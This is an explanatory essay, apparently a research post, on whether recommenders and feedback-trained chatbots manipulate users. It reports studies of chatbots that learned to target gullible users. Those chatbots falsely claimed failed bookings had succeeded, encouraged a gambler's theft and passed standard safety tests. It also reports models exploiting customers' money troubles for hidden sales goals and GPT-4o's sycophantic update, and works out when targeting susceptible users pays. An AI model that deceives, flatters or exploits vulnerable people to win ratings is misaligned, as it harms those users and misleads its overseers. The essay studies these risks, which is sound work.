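Once more than about 83% of users are susceptible, the imperfect classifier does worse than no classifier, because it misses a fifth of the users worth pushing.

The classifier also fails when susceptible users are rare. If 5% of a million users are susceptible, it flags 40,000 of them and 95,000 others. With a stricter cut-off that flagged only 40% of susceptible users and 1% of the rest, the system would flag 20,000 and 9,500, and pushing would be worthwhile whenever more than about 2.6% of users were susceptible. A tamperer can do well with a mediocre user model if it leaves alone everyone whose classification is uncertain. A language model trained on simulated user feedback has learned to single out gullible users.

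A system with no advance knowledge could find susceptible users by trial. Suppose it shows B to everyone six times, continues with those who clicked at least three times, and goes back to A for the rest. It would then continue showing B to 76% of susceptible users and 26% of the others. Over ten recommendations, this lowers the required share only from 51% to 48%, because most of the loss comes during the trial. Over a hundred, it lowers the required share from 35% to 17%. A longer horizon can therefore make up for a poor user model. To follow this rule, the system only has to count how often it showed B to each user and how often the user clicked.

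Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, ran a simulation in which a recommender with very simple records faced different kinds of user. Each simulated user's decisions combined habit and planning:

$$Q = \beta\,Q_{\text{planned}} + (1-\beta)\,Q_{\text{habit}}$$

where each $Q$ is the value she places on an action and a low $\beta$ means that habit dominates. The recommender kept running averages of how she responded to each of four options. It gained a point when she accepted a recommendation and lost one when she refused.

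When the recommender only maximised engagement, most of the users for whom most content was addictive became addicted, under Livella and colleagues' behavioural definition. Users for whom most content was not addictive gradually left the platform. The recommender therefore did not need a detailed model of any user to get the susceptible group addicted. But the researchers chose how addictive the content was for each group, so their simulation cannot be used to estimate how many real users are susceptible.

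The exact percentages in the A/B example depend on invented users too. More generally, if a successful push gains $G$, a failed one loses $L$, and the system flags a share $t$ of susceptible users and $f$ of the others, pushing pays when

$$s > \frac{fL}{tG + fL}$$

If failed pushes lose the system nothing, $L$ is zero and the system can push every user without any information about them. The larger the loss from a failure, the more the system gains from a good user model.

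### Does tailoring make a message more persuasive?

A user model can help a system choose which users to try to influence, and also what to show or say to them. Most experiments on personalised persuasion test the second use.

An influential 2017 study by Matz and colleagues reached more than 3.5 million people with Facebook advertisements. Advertisements matched to people's extraversion or openness to experience, as inferred from their Facebook likes, produced up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or generic ones. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook's software chose who saw each advertisement, so the groups may have differed in other ways, as in the Alice and Bob problem.

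Language models made it easy to write a separate message for each person. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarises four 2024 studies by Matz and colleagues, with 1,788 participants in total, in which personalised messages from ChatGPT were more influential than non-personalised ones. The messages were about subjects such as exercise, the environment and charity.

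In a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 900 people debated either GPT-4 or other people. GPT-4 with personal information had a success rate of 64.4%, and its odds of persuasion were 81.2% higher than those of human debaters without that information. The two figures express much the same result, since odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of 64.4%. The 81.2% increase is not the effect of personalisation alone, because the comparison also replaces a human with GPT-4.

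*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared AI systems that had personal information about participants with systems that did not. Its three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 and then talked with a model that argued for it.

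The researchers tried three kinds of personalisation. In the first, they put the participant's initial rating and her explanation of it into the model's instructions. In the second, they trained the model on past conversations, along with participants' views and nine facts about them, such as age and political party. In the third, they used the same information to train a second model, which picked the most promising of several possible replies.

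Overall, personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the 9.4-point average effect of a conversation. No personalisation method added more than 1 point in any study. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

Hackenburg and colleagues' result is better evidence of what personal data add, because the comparison is direct and the sample is large. It could still understate the value of personal data, since a model without a profile learns about the participant as they talk. If she says that a policy would raise her rent, the model can respond to that. Dana doesn't explain her concerns to a video feed, so a stored profile might make more difference there.

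Results may also depend on the subject. The same facts about a tax can persuade many different people, but an advertisement for a film has to suit individual tastes. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), based on work by Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, gives the example of a science-fiction fan who might dislike the dragons and elves in a fantasy film. It says that in existing research, individualised messages generally do better than generic ones, but that demographic facts may be too broad to help much.

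Research on personalised persuasion is limited. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only one of the studies it reviewed explicitly implemented personalisation. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) still describes the findings as divided, with some studies favouring tailored messages and other, large studies finding that they add little over strong generic prompts.

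A persuader may learn more from one question about the issue than from a long demographic profile, because how far people move may depend more on their existing views than on their age or personality. In the 2025 experiments, the average effect was 15.2 points among participants who initially disagreed, compared with 9.4 overall. In their 2026 experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 characteristics of participants affected the AI's advantage over human persuaders. Only initial agreement and knowledge of the issue clearly did. The AI's lead was 8.7 points among participants with relatively low initial agreement and 3.7 among those with relatively high agreement, although those who agreed more also had less room to move.

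Personalisation can also backfire if the system's model of the user is wrong. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people short appeals from six cancer charities and let them donate any part of a ten-cent bonus. Each appeal was generic, tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, or tailored to a different kind of reader. In the first experiment, with 658 participants, mismatched appeals did worse, but correctly personalised ones did no better than generic ones. In the second, with 642 participants, correct personalisation helped.

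Similarly, the wrong written profile made predictions worse than no profile in Spotify's test. When a language model ranked five tracks for a user, it scored 0.776 with the user's own profile, 0.656 with no profile and 0.477 with someone else's. For a system that tampers, mistakes like these increase the loss from a failed push. If that loss rose from 2.0 to 3.0 clicks in the A/B example, the system with the 80% classifier would need about 16% of users to be susceptible instead of 12%.

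## What happens when one system meets all three conditions?

A system with a long horizon can manipulate users with a poorer user model, and one with stronger actions can do so with a shorter horizon. The sourdough example is simple enough to work out the limits of these trade-offs. Conversational assistants trained on user feedback are the clearest case of a system that combines powerful actions with detailed knowledge of the user, but there is much less published evidence about their horizon.

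### How far can one strength replace another?

Suppose a user like Dana needs $k$ evenings of sourdough to get hooked, and the app's objective counts $H$ evenings. Compared with pasta every night, the campaign gains $9H - 13k$ minutes from each user who gets hooked. It loses $4k$ from each user who doesn't, if the app goes back to pasta after $k$ evenings. The campaign pays when the share of susceptible users among those who see it satisfies

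$$s > \frac{4k}{9(H-k)}$$

Stronger actions reduce $k$, a longer horizon raises $H$, and a better user model raises $s$ by leaving out people who wouldn't respond.

| Evenings needed to hook a user | Horizon of 2 evenings | Horizon of 8 evenings | Horizon of 30 evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | Never pays | 74% | 9% |
| One | 44% | 6% | 1.5% |

An app that can hook people in one evening and counts viewing time over thirty evenings needs hardly any user model, because the campaign increases total viewing time even if only one user in sixty-five is susceptible. But even a perfect user model cannot raise $s$ above 100%, so the horizon $H$ has to be greater than $13k/9$. If hooking someone takes five evenings, the horizon must be longer than about seven. An app that counts only tonight's minutes would have to hook the user well before the evening is over. A conversation might work that quickly,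 but a few bread clips almost certainly wouldn't.

### The eight combinations

The table below treats a horizon as long if training counts anything after the user's immediate response, and a user model as rich if the system works from a long history or a personal profile. Two of the examples come from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, in which Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. Another comes from *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, in which Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the Meta AI chatbot to attract heart-shaped "Love" reactions.

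| Horizon | Content | User model | System | Influence it could exert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Selected | Thin | A news bandit such as LinUCB | Accidental drift towards whatever gets clicks |
| Short | Selected | Rich | LinkedIn's feed ranker | The same drift, with a closer fit to existing tastes |
| Short | Generated | Thin | Meta AI trained on Love reactions (Han and colleagues) | Flattery and a warmer tone |
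| Short | Generated | Rich | Simulated therapy chatbot (Williams and colleagues) | Encouraging bad habits in users who reward it |
| Long | Selected | Thin | Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated news recommender | Polarising readers, then serving their side |
| Long | Selected | Rich | Kuaishou's system for bringing users back sooner | Building a habit, though it cannot single out a topic |
| Long | Generated | Thin | Simulated advice chatbot (Williams and colleagues) | Steering users into an act that improves later ratings |
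| Long | Generated | Rich | | |

"Long" here ranges from the advice chatbot's two-turn conversations to Kuaishou's system, which gives weight to visits weeks away. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) also trains models on how a dialogue later turns out, in emotional support and in persuasion for good causes. Training can therefore credit a reply for what happens later in a conversation, though a conversation is much shorter than months of use.

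The last row is empty because none of the research systems or Meta and OpenAI products described below clearly belongs there. An assistant would belong there if it remembered each user for months and was rewarded when they kept coming back.

### Training a chatbot on simulated users

Someone who asks a chatbot which flight to book, or whether to take up smoking again, is asking for a recommendation. The chatbot picks an option and writes the argument for it. Williams and colleagues wanted to know what such a system would learn if its training rewarded approval from the person it advised.

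They built four settings:

- In therapy conversations, users describe a problem such as gambling, drinking or theft, and many want permission to continue.
- In booking conversations, the chatbot tries to reserve a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool fails. Users cannot see the error.
- In advice conversations, users are unsure whether to do something risky for the first time. If they do it, they have a good experience and tend to rate the chatbot's later replies more highly.
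- In political conversations, users ask questions that reveal their own views.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 openings for these conversations. Another language model, usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The chatbot also started out as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training.

In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They trained the chatbot on both groups with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which can learn from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need two replies to the same message. The updated chatbot produced the conversations for the next round, and the rounds continued until ratings stopped rising.

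At first, every user was "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. The chatbot learned this behaviour within a few rounds. It told users that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the dangers of risky choices and agreed with extreme political views. When a pharmacist with a gambling habit asked whether she could sell medication from work to buy lottery tickets, it called the plan clever and advised her to keep a close eye on the inventory. Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

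### The vulnerable 2%

It is implausible that everyone in therapy wants encouragement to gamble, so in that setting Williams and colleagues mixed gameable users with others who rated sensible advice more highly. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful behaviour while treating nearly everyone else appropriately.

A small share is enough because the profile lets the chatbot treat everyone else normally, as with the perfect classifier in the A/B example. But a smaller group provides fewer training examples.

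The 2% was a setting in the simulation of one small model, so it is not an estimate of how many real people are vulnerable. The profiles also made gameable users easy to identify by describing them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. But the researchers got similar results without that hint, in tests where half the users were gameable. In one, the only difference between the profiles was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could distinguish them only by the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

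The main therapy experiment involved a single reply and a single rating, so the finding about the 2% doesn't depend on a long horizon. The users already wanted to drink or gamble, and the chatbot got its reward by agreeing, without having to change their preferences first.

The advice setting is closer to user tampering, because a reply can earn credit for leading the user to act, which improves her later ratings. Williams and colleagues still call what they found "feedback gaming" because they reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training was too unstable to produce clearly more harm than with one or two steps, so the effect of a long horizon remains largely untested.

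### Remedies that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues added standard safety data to each round of training. Even when it made up 75% of the data, it did little to stop the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. But it did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), so a company that relied on those tests could have concluded that the remedy had worked. When 2% of users were gameable, the tests could not distinguish the harmful chatbot from the original even without added safety data.

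The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In therapy and politics, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, yet the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The filter often missed this, although the researchers had told GPT-4o-mini that users couldn't see the booking error and that hiding the error was deception.

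A later study, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), uses similar therapy, advice and political settings with gameable users. It finds that safety training can make harmful behaviour either more or less severe, depending on the environment's design. This fits the earlier mixed results and suggests that a remedy that works in one product may not work in another.

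### What simulated users leave out

In these experiments, one language model learns what another language model rates highly. Real users may be harder to please with bad advice, or may find out on arrival that their hotel room was never booked. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their settings are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and risky choices that lead to better ratings. They wanted to show that the behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it would.

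Testing this on real people with addictions would be hard to justify. Williams and colleagues instead cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people evaluating their answers. This is evidence for the general mechanism in real people, but the evaluators were judging factual and coding answers, not asking for help with their own lives.

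### Do newer models exploit vulnerable users?

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models, most of them much newer. They wrote a sales goal into the hidden instructions that a business gives its website assistant, rather than training the models on feedback. The goal always favored the option that the model would not have recommended by itself.

In one case, an airline customer who says that money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 samples. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and cited the customer's lack of money as a reason.

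Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money trouble to do so. To isolate the effect of vulnerability, Jiang and colleagues compared customers who said money was tight with otherwise similar customers who said it was not an issue. Among nine open models, the sales goal increased how often models used customers' finances to persuade them by 10.4 percentage points more when customers said money was tight. In the newest Gemini model tested, the difference was 21.6 points.

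But not every newer model was worse. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies under any of the instructions. GPT-5.4-mini pushed it in 31.3% of replies when the instructions stated the goal openly, but it was less likely to exploit customers who were short of money than other customers.

Without special training, these models turned a disclosed weakness into a sales argument. But the researchers supplied the goal, the customers were synthetic, and nobody bought anything. The study does not show whether training on real feedback would give a current model such a goal without anyone specifying it.

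### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, became more sycophantic after an update that involved real user feedback. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The update also included changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

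OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the launch process specifically measured sycophancy. The company launched the update anyway.

The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

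In this episode, training seems to have rewarded ChatGPT for pleasing people in the moment. OpenAI describes a process in which the model writes a reply to a prompt, reward signals score the reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Even if ChatGPT's replies could not have changed what anyone wanted later, many users would still have given flattering replies a thumbs-up, so the same training would probably still have produced flattery. By Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, that is not user tampering. The update may still have changed people, for instance by making an angry user angrier, but OpenAI published no measurements of that.

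In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That could discourage flattery that people enjoy now and later regret. But it would also lengthen the horizon, which could reward the model for making people easier to satisfy as well as for giving them better advice.

### Are assistants trained to bring people back?

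Han and colleagues at Meta trained a model to predict Love reactions, the hearts users give a chatbot's replies, from up to ten turns of conversation. They added the model's prediction to the chatbot's rewards for helpfulness and safety. They chose Love reactions partly because users who give more of them are more likely to stay. When the share of first-day replies to which a user gave a heart was ten percentage points higher, her odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher.

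In a live test, the version with the most weight on Love reactions (hearts) received 28% more of them. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so this is about 28 extra per 100,000 replies. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot also learned to say goodbye too often. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions.

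A system planning to keep people talking would be unlikely to send them away. The designers picked the signal with retention in mind, but the chatbot learned what earned a heart on the current reply. Han and colleagues leave training on retention itself to future work and note that such long-term signals are much harder to model.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct pursuit of engagement. Its models power AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta tested eight new versions for a week each, and seven raised engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them, among those who used them at all.

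The reinforcement learning optimised only one reply at a time. The model wrote the next reply in a fixed piece of conversation, and that reply was scored mainly by a second model that predicted which replies human annotators would find more engaging. Meta also predicted whether a user would answer within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but used those predictions only to help select training examples. Nie and colleagues found that the predictions were unsafe to optimise directly, partly because users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common.

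The weekly tests act as an outer loop, so they could still favour a version that made people more attached to their characters by Friday, though eight rounds allow little selection. Engagement could equally have risen because the characters were more entertaining.

These accounts do not show whether any assistant in use in 2026 is trained on retention. Nie and colleagues' paper appeared in March 2026, but its results stop in April 2025, the month of OpenAI's faulty update. Neither company discloses in these accounts how much weight, if any, it gives to return visits when training its current assistants.

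Some assistants already include memory and product recommendations. The GPT-4o update drew on memory, and Jiang and colleagues cite a count of more than 10,000 websites with third-party chatbot plug-ins, many of them for customer service. Bogen expects that pressure to raise money will push AI companies to use personal data to promote sponsored products or keep people using the assistant for longer. Even without advertising, she argues, memory helps a company keep customers who could otherwise switch to a similar chatbot. It can do this without changing anyone's preferences, because a user may stay just to avoid explaining herself again.

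An assistant can also remember its users and show advertisements without either affecting its training. An assistant would fill the empty row in the table if it knew the user well and its training rewarded a reply for a purchase or visit weeks later. It is unclear from Meta's and OpenAI's accounts whether purchases, advertising revenue or stored memories affect the reward for any current assistant.

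## What do experiments on real users show?

We would not know how much Meta's and OpenAI's assistants change people even if the companies published every detail of the assistants' rewards. To measure such changes, researchers give randomly chosen groups different recommendations and compare the groups afterwards. This method can establish a preference shift, but not tampering.

Laboratory experiments control exactly what people see, but usually for less than an hour. Audits compare what two feeds would show the same person, which reveals which content an algorithm promotes but not how it affects people over time. Field experiments change real feeds for weeks or months, but they often replace a whole algorithm at once, so it is hard to tell which recommendations had an effect.

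### Ratings and advertisements

A recommender can influence what people say they like just by displaying a prediction. In three laboratory experiments, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (*Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, 2013) showed people a system's rating of a television programme and then asked for their own. Viewers' ratings moved towards the displayed rating, in proportion to how far the experimenters had shifted it. The effect also depended on how reliable viewers thought the system was, so it didn't come only from seeing a number.

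Suppose Dana would give a baking show three stars, but the app displays a prediction of four and her rating moves 30% of the way towards it, to 3.3. The prediction was off by one star, but the logged error is only 0.7. A system scored on accuracy can therefore improve its score by influencing her, even with a horizon of one step. But the experiments measured ratings straight after viewing, and Dana may be no more likely to watch the next episode.

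Google has measured a more lasting change. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, tested whether the advertisements beside search results change how willing people are to click on later ones. They showed two groups different advertisements, typically for about three months, and then treated both groups identically. Any remaining difference had to come from what the users had experienced earlier. The same check could show whether Kuaishou's growing number of app openings came from new habits.

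This design gives results only at the end. To follow the change as it happened, Hohnhold and colleagues added a third group, drawing new members every day from users who normally saw the ordinary advertisements. On any day, this group and the long-term group saw the same new version, but only the long-term group had been seeing it for weeks. Across ten changes to the system, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly.

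Better advertisements made people more willing to click on later ones. Google changed its auction in 2011 to account for an advertisement's long-term effect, and it roughly halved the number of advertisements on its mobile pages over two years. A short test might have favoured more advertisements. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) point out in *Focus on the Long-Term* that short-term effects don't always predict long-term ones.

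Google's auction comes close to user tampering as Kasirzadeh and Evans define it, because it ranks advertisements differently than it would if users' willingness to click were fixed. But Google's researchers measured the effect across the whole population and engineers deliberately changed the ranking, whereas the worry about recommenders is that training might produce such a strategy without anyone designing it. Users may also have learned only that the advertisements were worth looking at, without coming to want anything new. The example still shows that a real platform can profit by giving up some immediate return to change how its users behave later.

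### Political feeds

Most field experiments on feeds measure political attitudes and usually report effects in standard deviations. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile of the population to about the 54th.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter over two weeks in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets from the engagement-based feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet without being told which feed it came from.

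The political tweets that the algorithm selected expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. After reading them, users felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about those opponents. These were reactions to single tweets, and Milli and colleagues leave open whether the reactions last.

Two large experiments on Meta's platforms during the 2020 US election tested for lasting effects and found none. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. The users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. But neither their political knowledge nor their affective polarisation (how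 much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other) changed significantly. The other experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut what 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight types of attitudes.

Recommended videos also had little effect on polarization in the short term. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments on 8,883 people, using videos about gun control and the minimum wage. In three experiments, participants watched a first video and then repeatedly chose the next from four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others the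 recommendations were evenly split. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

The recommendations affected which videos people chose and how long they watched, but had little effect on their political attitudes. *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, from Penn's Computational Social Science Lab, reports that the average participant watched for 23 minutes. Dana's tastes change only after five evenings of sourdough clips, so an experiment this short would find no effect on her.

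### Switching an algorithm on

An experiment on X (formerly Twitter) did find an effect on attitudes, but only among people who switched to the algorithmic feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 active American users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could test the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

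| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Believing that the investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All attitudes to policy and current news combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

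The figures are in standard deviations, and a positive figure for an attitude means a shift to the right. Every effect of switching on except the last is statistically significant, and no effect of switching off is. For the combined measure of attitudes, the 95% confidence interval for switching on is 0.04 to 0.21. The published estimates imply an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 for switching off, which excludes a full reversal of the effect of switching on.

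The accounts people followed probably explain part of the asymmetry. The algorithm showed more conservative posts, more posts by political activists and fewer posts by news organisations. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, and those accounts would have kept appearing even in a chronological feed. People who switched it off mostly kept the accounts they already followed. Similarly, if the app had hooked Dana on bread last year and researchers now gave her a chronological feed, she would still follow the bakers, and the researchers might conclude that the app's algorithm had never influenced her.

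Differences between the groups might also explain the results. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. The results held when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on the measured characteristics, but the groups may also have differed in ways that nobody measured. The effects of switching on the algorithmic feed seem to come mostly from Republicans and independents.

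The experiment is good evidence that the algorithm shifted political attitudes, but it doesn't show why the algorithm favoured conservative posts. Those posts may have attracted more engagement, or the company may have preferred them. Neither explanation would require the system to have learned that changing people's politics helps it meet its objective.

Researchers can also re-rank posts themselves. One experiment, cited by Gauthier and colleagues, moved posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in X's feed, and this influenced affective polarisation. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain thinks this helps explain the mixed results, because changing how much partisan content people see often has little effect, while changing how much animosity they see has a measurable one. The expert adds that the experiment took place during the most heated phase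 of the 2024 election and measured only short-term effects.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Budak, Kamin and Rutherford, 2026) tested five alternative ranking algorithms on Facebook, X and Reddit through a browser extension. Of the 17,095 people who installed it in the summer of 2024, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, so the results describe people willing to leave such software running. Budak and colleagues report that re-ranking reduced polarisation "without sacrificing engagement". If that is right, the existing feeds gained little or no engagement from polarising these users, so optimising for engagement would have done little to train their rankers to polarise them.

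### How much could a null result miss?

In Meta's 2020 experiments, the estimated effects on affective polarisation were all below 0.03 standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals extending about 0.03 on either side. These estimates are precise enough to rule out a large, quick drop in the average user's partisanship when the algorithm is switched off, but not a slow change.

Affective polarisation in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, or about 0.03 a year. The surveys took place about six weeks into the experiments, on average. Even if feeds had caused all of that growth at a steady rate, six weeks without the algorithm would have prevented a rise of only about 0.003 standard deviations. That is a tenth of the experiments' margin of error, so they could not have detected it.

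Other evidence makes it unlikely that feeds caused most of the growth in polarisation. Polarisation in the United States had been rising for about twenty years before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012, it rose most among the groups least likely to use the internet. Other countries with social media have not seen a consistent rise.

An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If 2% of users changed by one standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would change by 0.02 standard deviations, which is within Meta's margin of error. This matters for manipulation because a system with a good user model would target only the few users who are susceptible. To find such an effect, researchers would have to identify those users in advance or recruit far more people. Liu and colleagues say their experiments cannot rule out effects on small vulnerable groups either.

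These experiments also don't measure effects that work through other people. A user who moves to a chronological feed still sees posts by people whose feeds are algorithmic. If creators have learned to write angrier posts because those rank well, users of both feeds see angrier posts, and comparing the two groups won't reveal that part of the algorithm's influence.

Some attitudes may also take longer to change. The University of St.Gallen suggests this as a reason why the X experiment shifted opinions on current issues but not party identity. Platforms can run much longer experiments. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the music service Pandora spent 21 months playing different amounts of advertising to nine groups totalling almost 35 million listeners. A political experiment of that length would be harder to justify, because the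 platform would be keeping some people on a feed it suspected of changing their views.

### Did users already want it?

Even if a feed makes people more extreme, it may have shown them extreme content only because they were already clicking on it, as reallyeli guessed in the discussion of zdgroff's post.

Several studies of YouTube support this explanation. In the research that Liu and colleagues review, people often reached radical videos through links on other websites, and viewers of extreme channels tended to be subscribers already. In tests with automated accounts, a history of extremist viewing soon stopped affecting YouTube's recommendations once the account switched to moderate videos. Manoel Ribeiro, who co-wrote a study of YouTube's recommendations, says in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) that someone who followed the algorithm at random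 would probably see less radical content than they typically do.

However, another study with automated accounts found that videos became slightly more extreme on average as the accounts followed more recommendations. Most of this research also took place after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, so it is weaker evidence about earlier versions. And a subscription doesn't prove that someone wanted the content before the algorithm influenced them. X's algorithm influenced which accounts people chose to follow, and YouTube's may have influenced subscriptions in the same way.

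In the Twitter audit, Milli and colleagues distinguished between the posts users say they want and the posts they engage with. They asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Users rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed, although Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm. The algorithm ranked tweets using predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or looking at it for at least two minutes. A system like this will show angry tweets if they get more immediate replies, whether or not they change the people who read them.

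When Milli and colleagues rebuilt each user's feed from the tweets that the user said they wanted, it contained less anger and less hostility towards the user's own side, but about as much hostility towards the other side as before.

### When users disagree with themselves

Kleinberg and colleagues explain how a platform can show people too much of something even if their preferences never change. In their model, people make choices in the moment that conflict with what they want on reflection. The platform wants to make its users happy but can observe only their engagement, so it may wrongly take a long session as a sign that the user is happy.

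Suppose, for example, that the first ten minutes of clips each evening are worth 20 points to Dana, and each minute after that takes away one point because she would rather be asleep. But she finds it hard to stop while the next clip looks tempting. If she stays for 15 minutes, the evening is worth 15 points. If the app makes its clips more tempting and she stays for 25 minutes, it is worth only 5. At 35 minutes it is worth −5, and if she realises this, she will delete the app.

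The app's data would show Dana's viewing time rising from 15 minutes to 25, then falling to zero after the next intended improvement. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, engagement likewise climbs steadily until users suddenly quit. Dana regrets many of her evenings and the app has served her badly, but she likes the same clips as before and values her sleep as much as ever.

In this model, more engagement can be good or bad for users depending on how the platform changes the content, so we can't tell from viewing time alone whether they are better off. Dana might watch for longer and also be happier if the app made the first ten minutes more useful, but she would watch for longer and be worse off if it only made each clip harder to turn off.

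The example also shows why giving up engagement now for more later doesn't prove tampering. A system that counted Dana's viewing over a whole year would keep her sessions under 30 minutes so that she didn't quit. It would lose some viewing time tonight without changing what she wants.

### What would distinguish tampering?

A system that tampers gives up immediate engagement to make a recommendation that increases later engagement only because it changes the user. In principle, a platform could look for this with a two-stage experiment. Suppose an app keeps recommending sourdough clips to people like Dana. For five evenings, it replaces those clips with pasta clips for a random half of these people. Then it shows both halves the same mixture of bread and pasta clips, regardless of what each person has watched.

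If the app is tampering, people in the blocked group will watch more at first because they prefer pasta. They will watch 30 minutes over the five evenings, while people shown the sourdough clips will watch 10. Later, the people who saw the sourdough clips will watch more bread videos than the blocked group. Other explanations predict different combinations of these results.

| Why the app recommends sourdough | Viewing while the app blocks it | Difference between the groups later |
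|---|---|---|
| People already like it | Falls | None |
| It is hard to stop watching, though they regret it | Falls | None |
| It gets the most viewing now, but also happens to change people | Falls | Yes |
| The app is testing whether they like it | Rises | None |
| The app is tampering | Rises | Yes |

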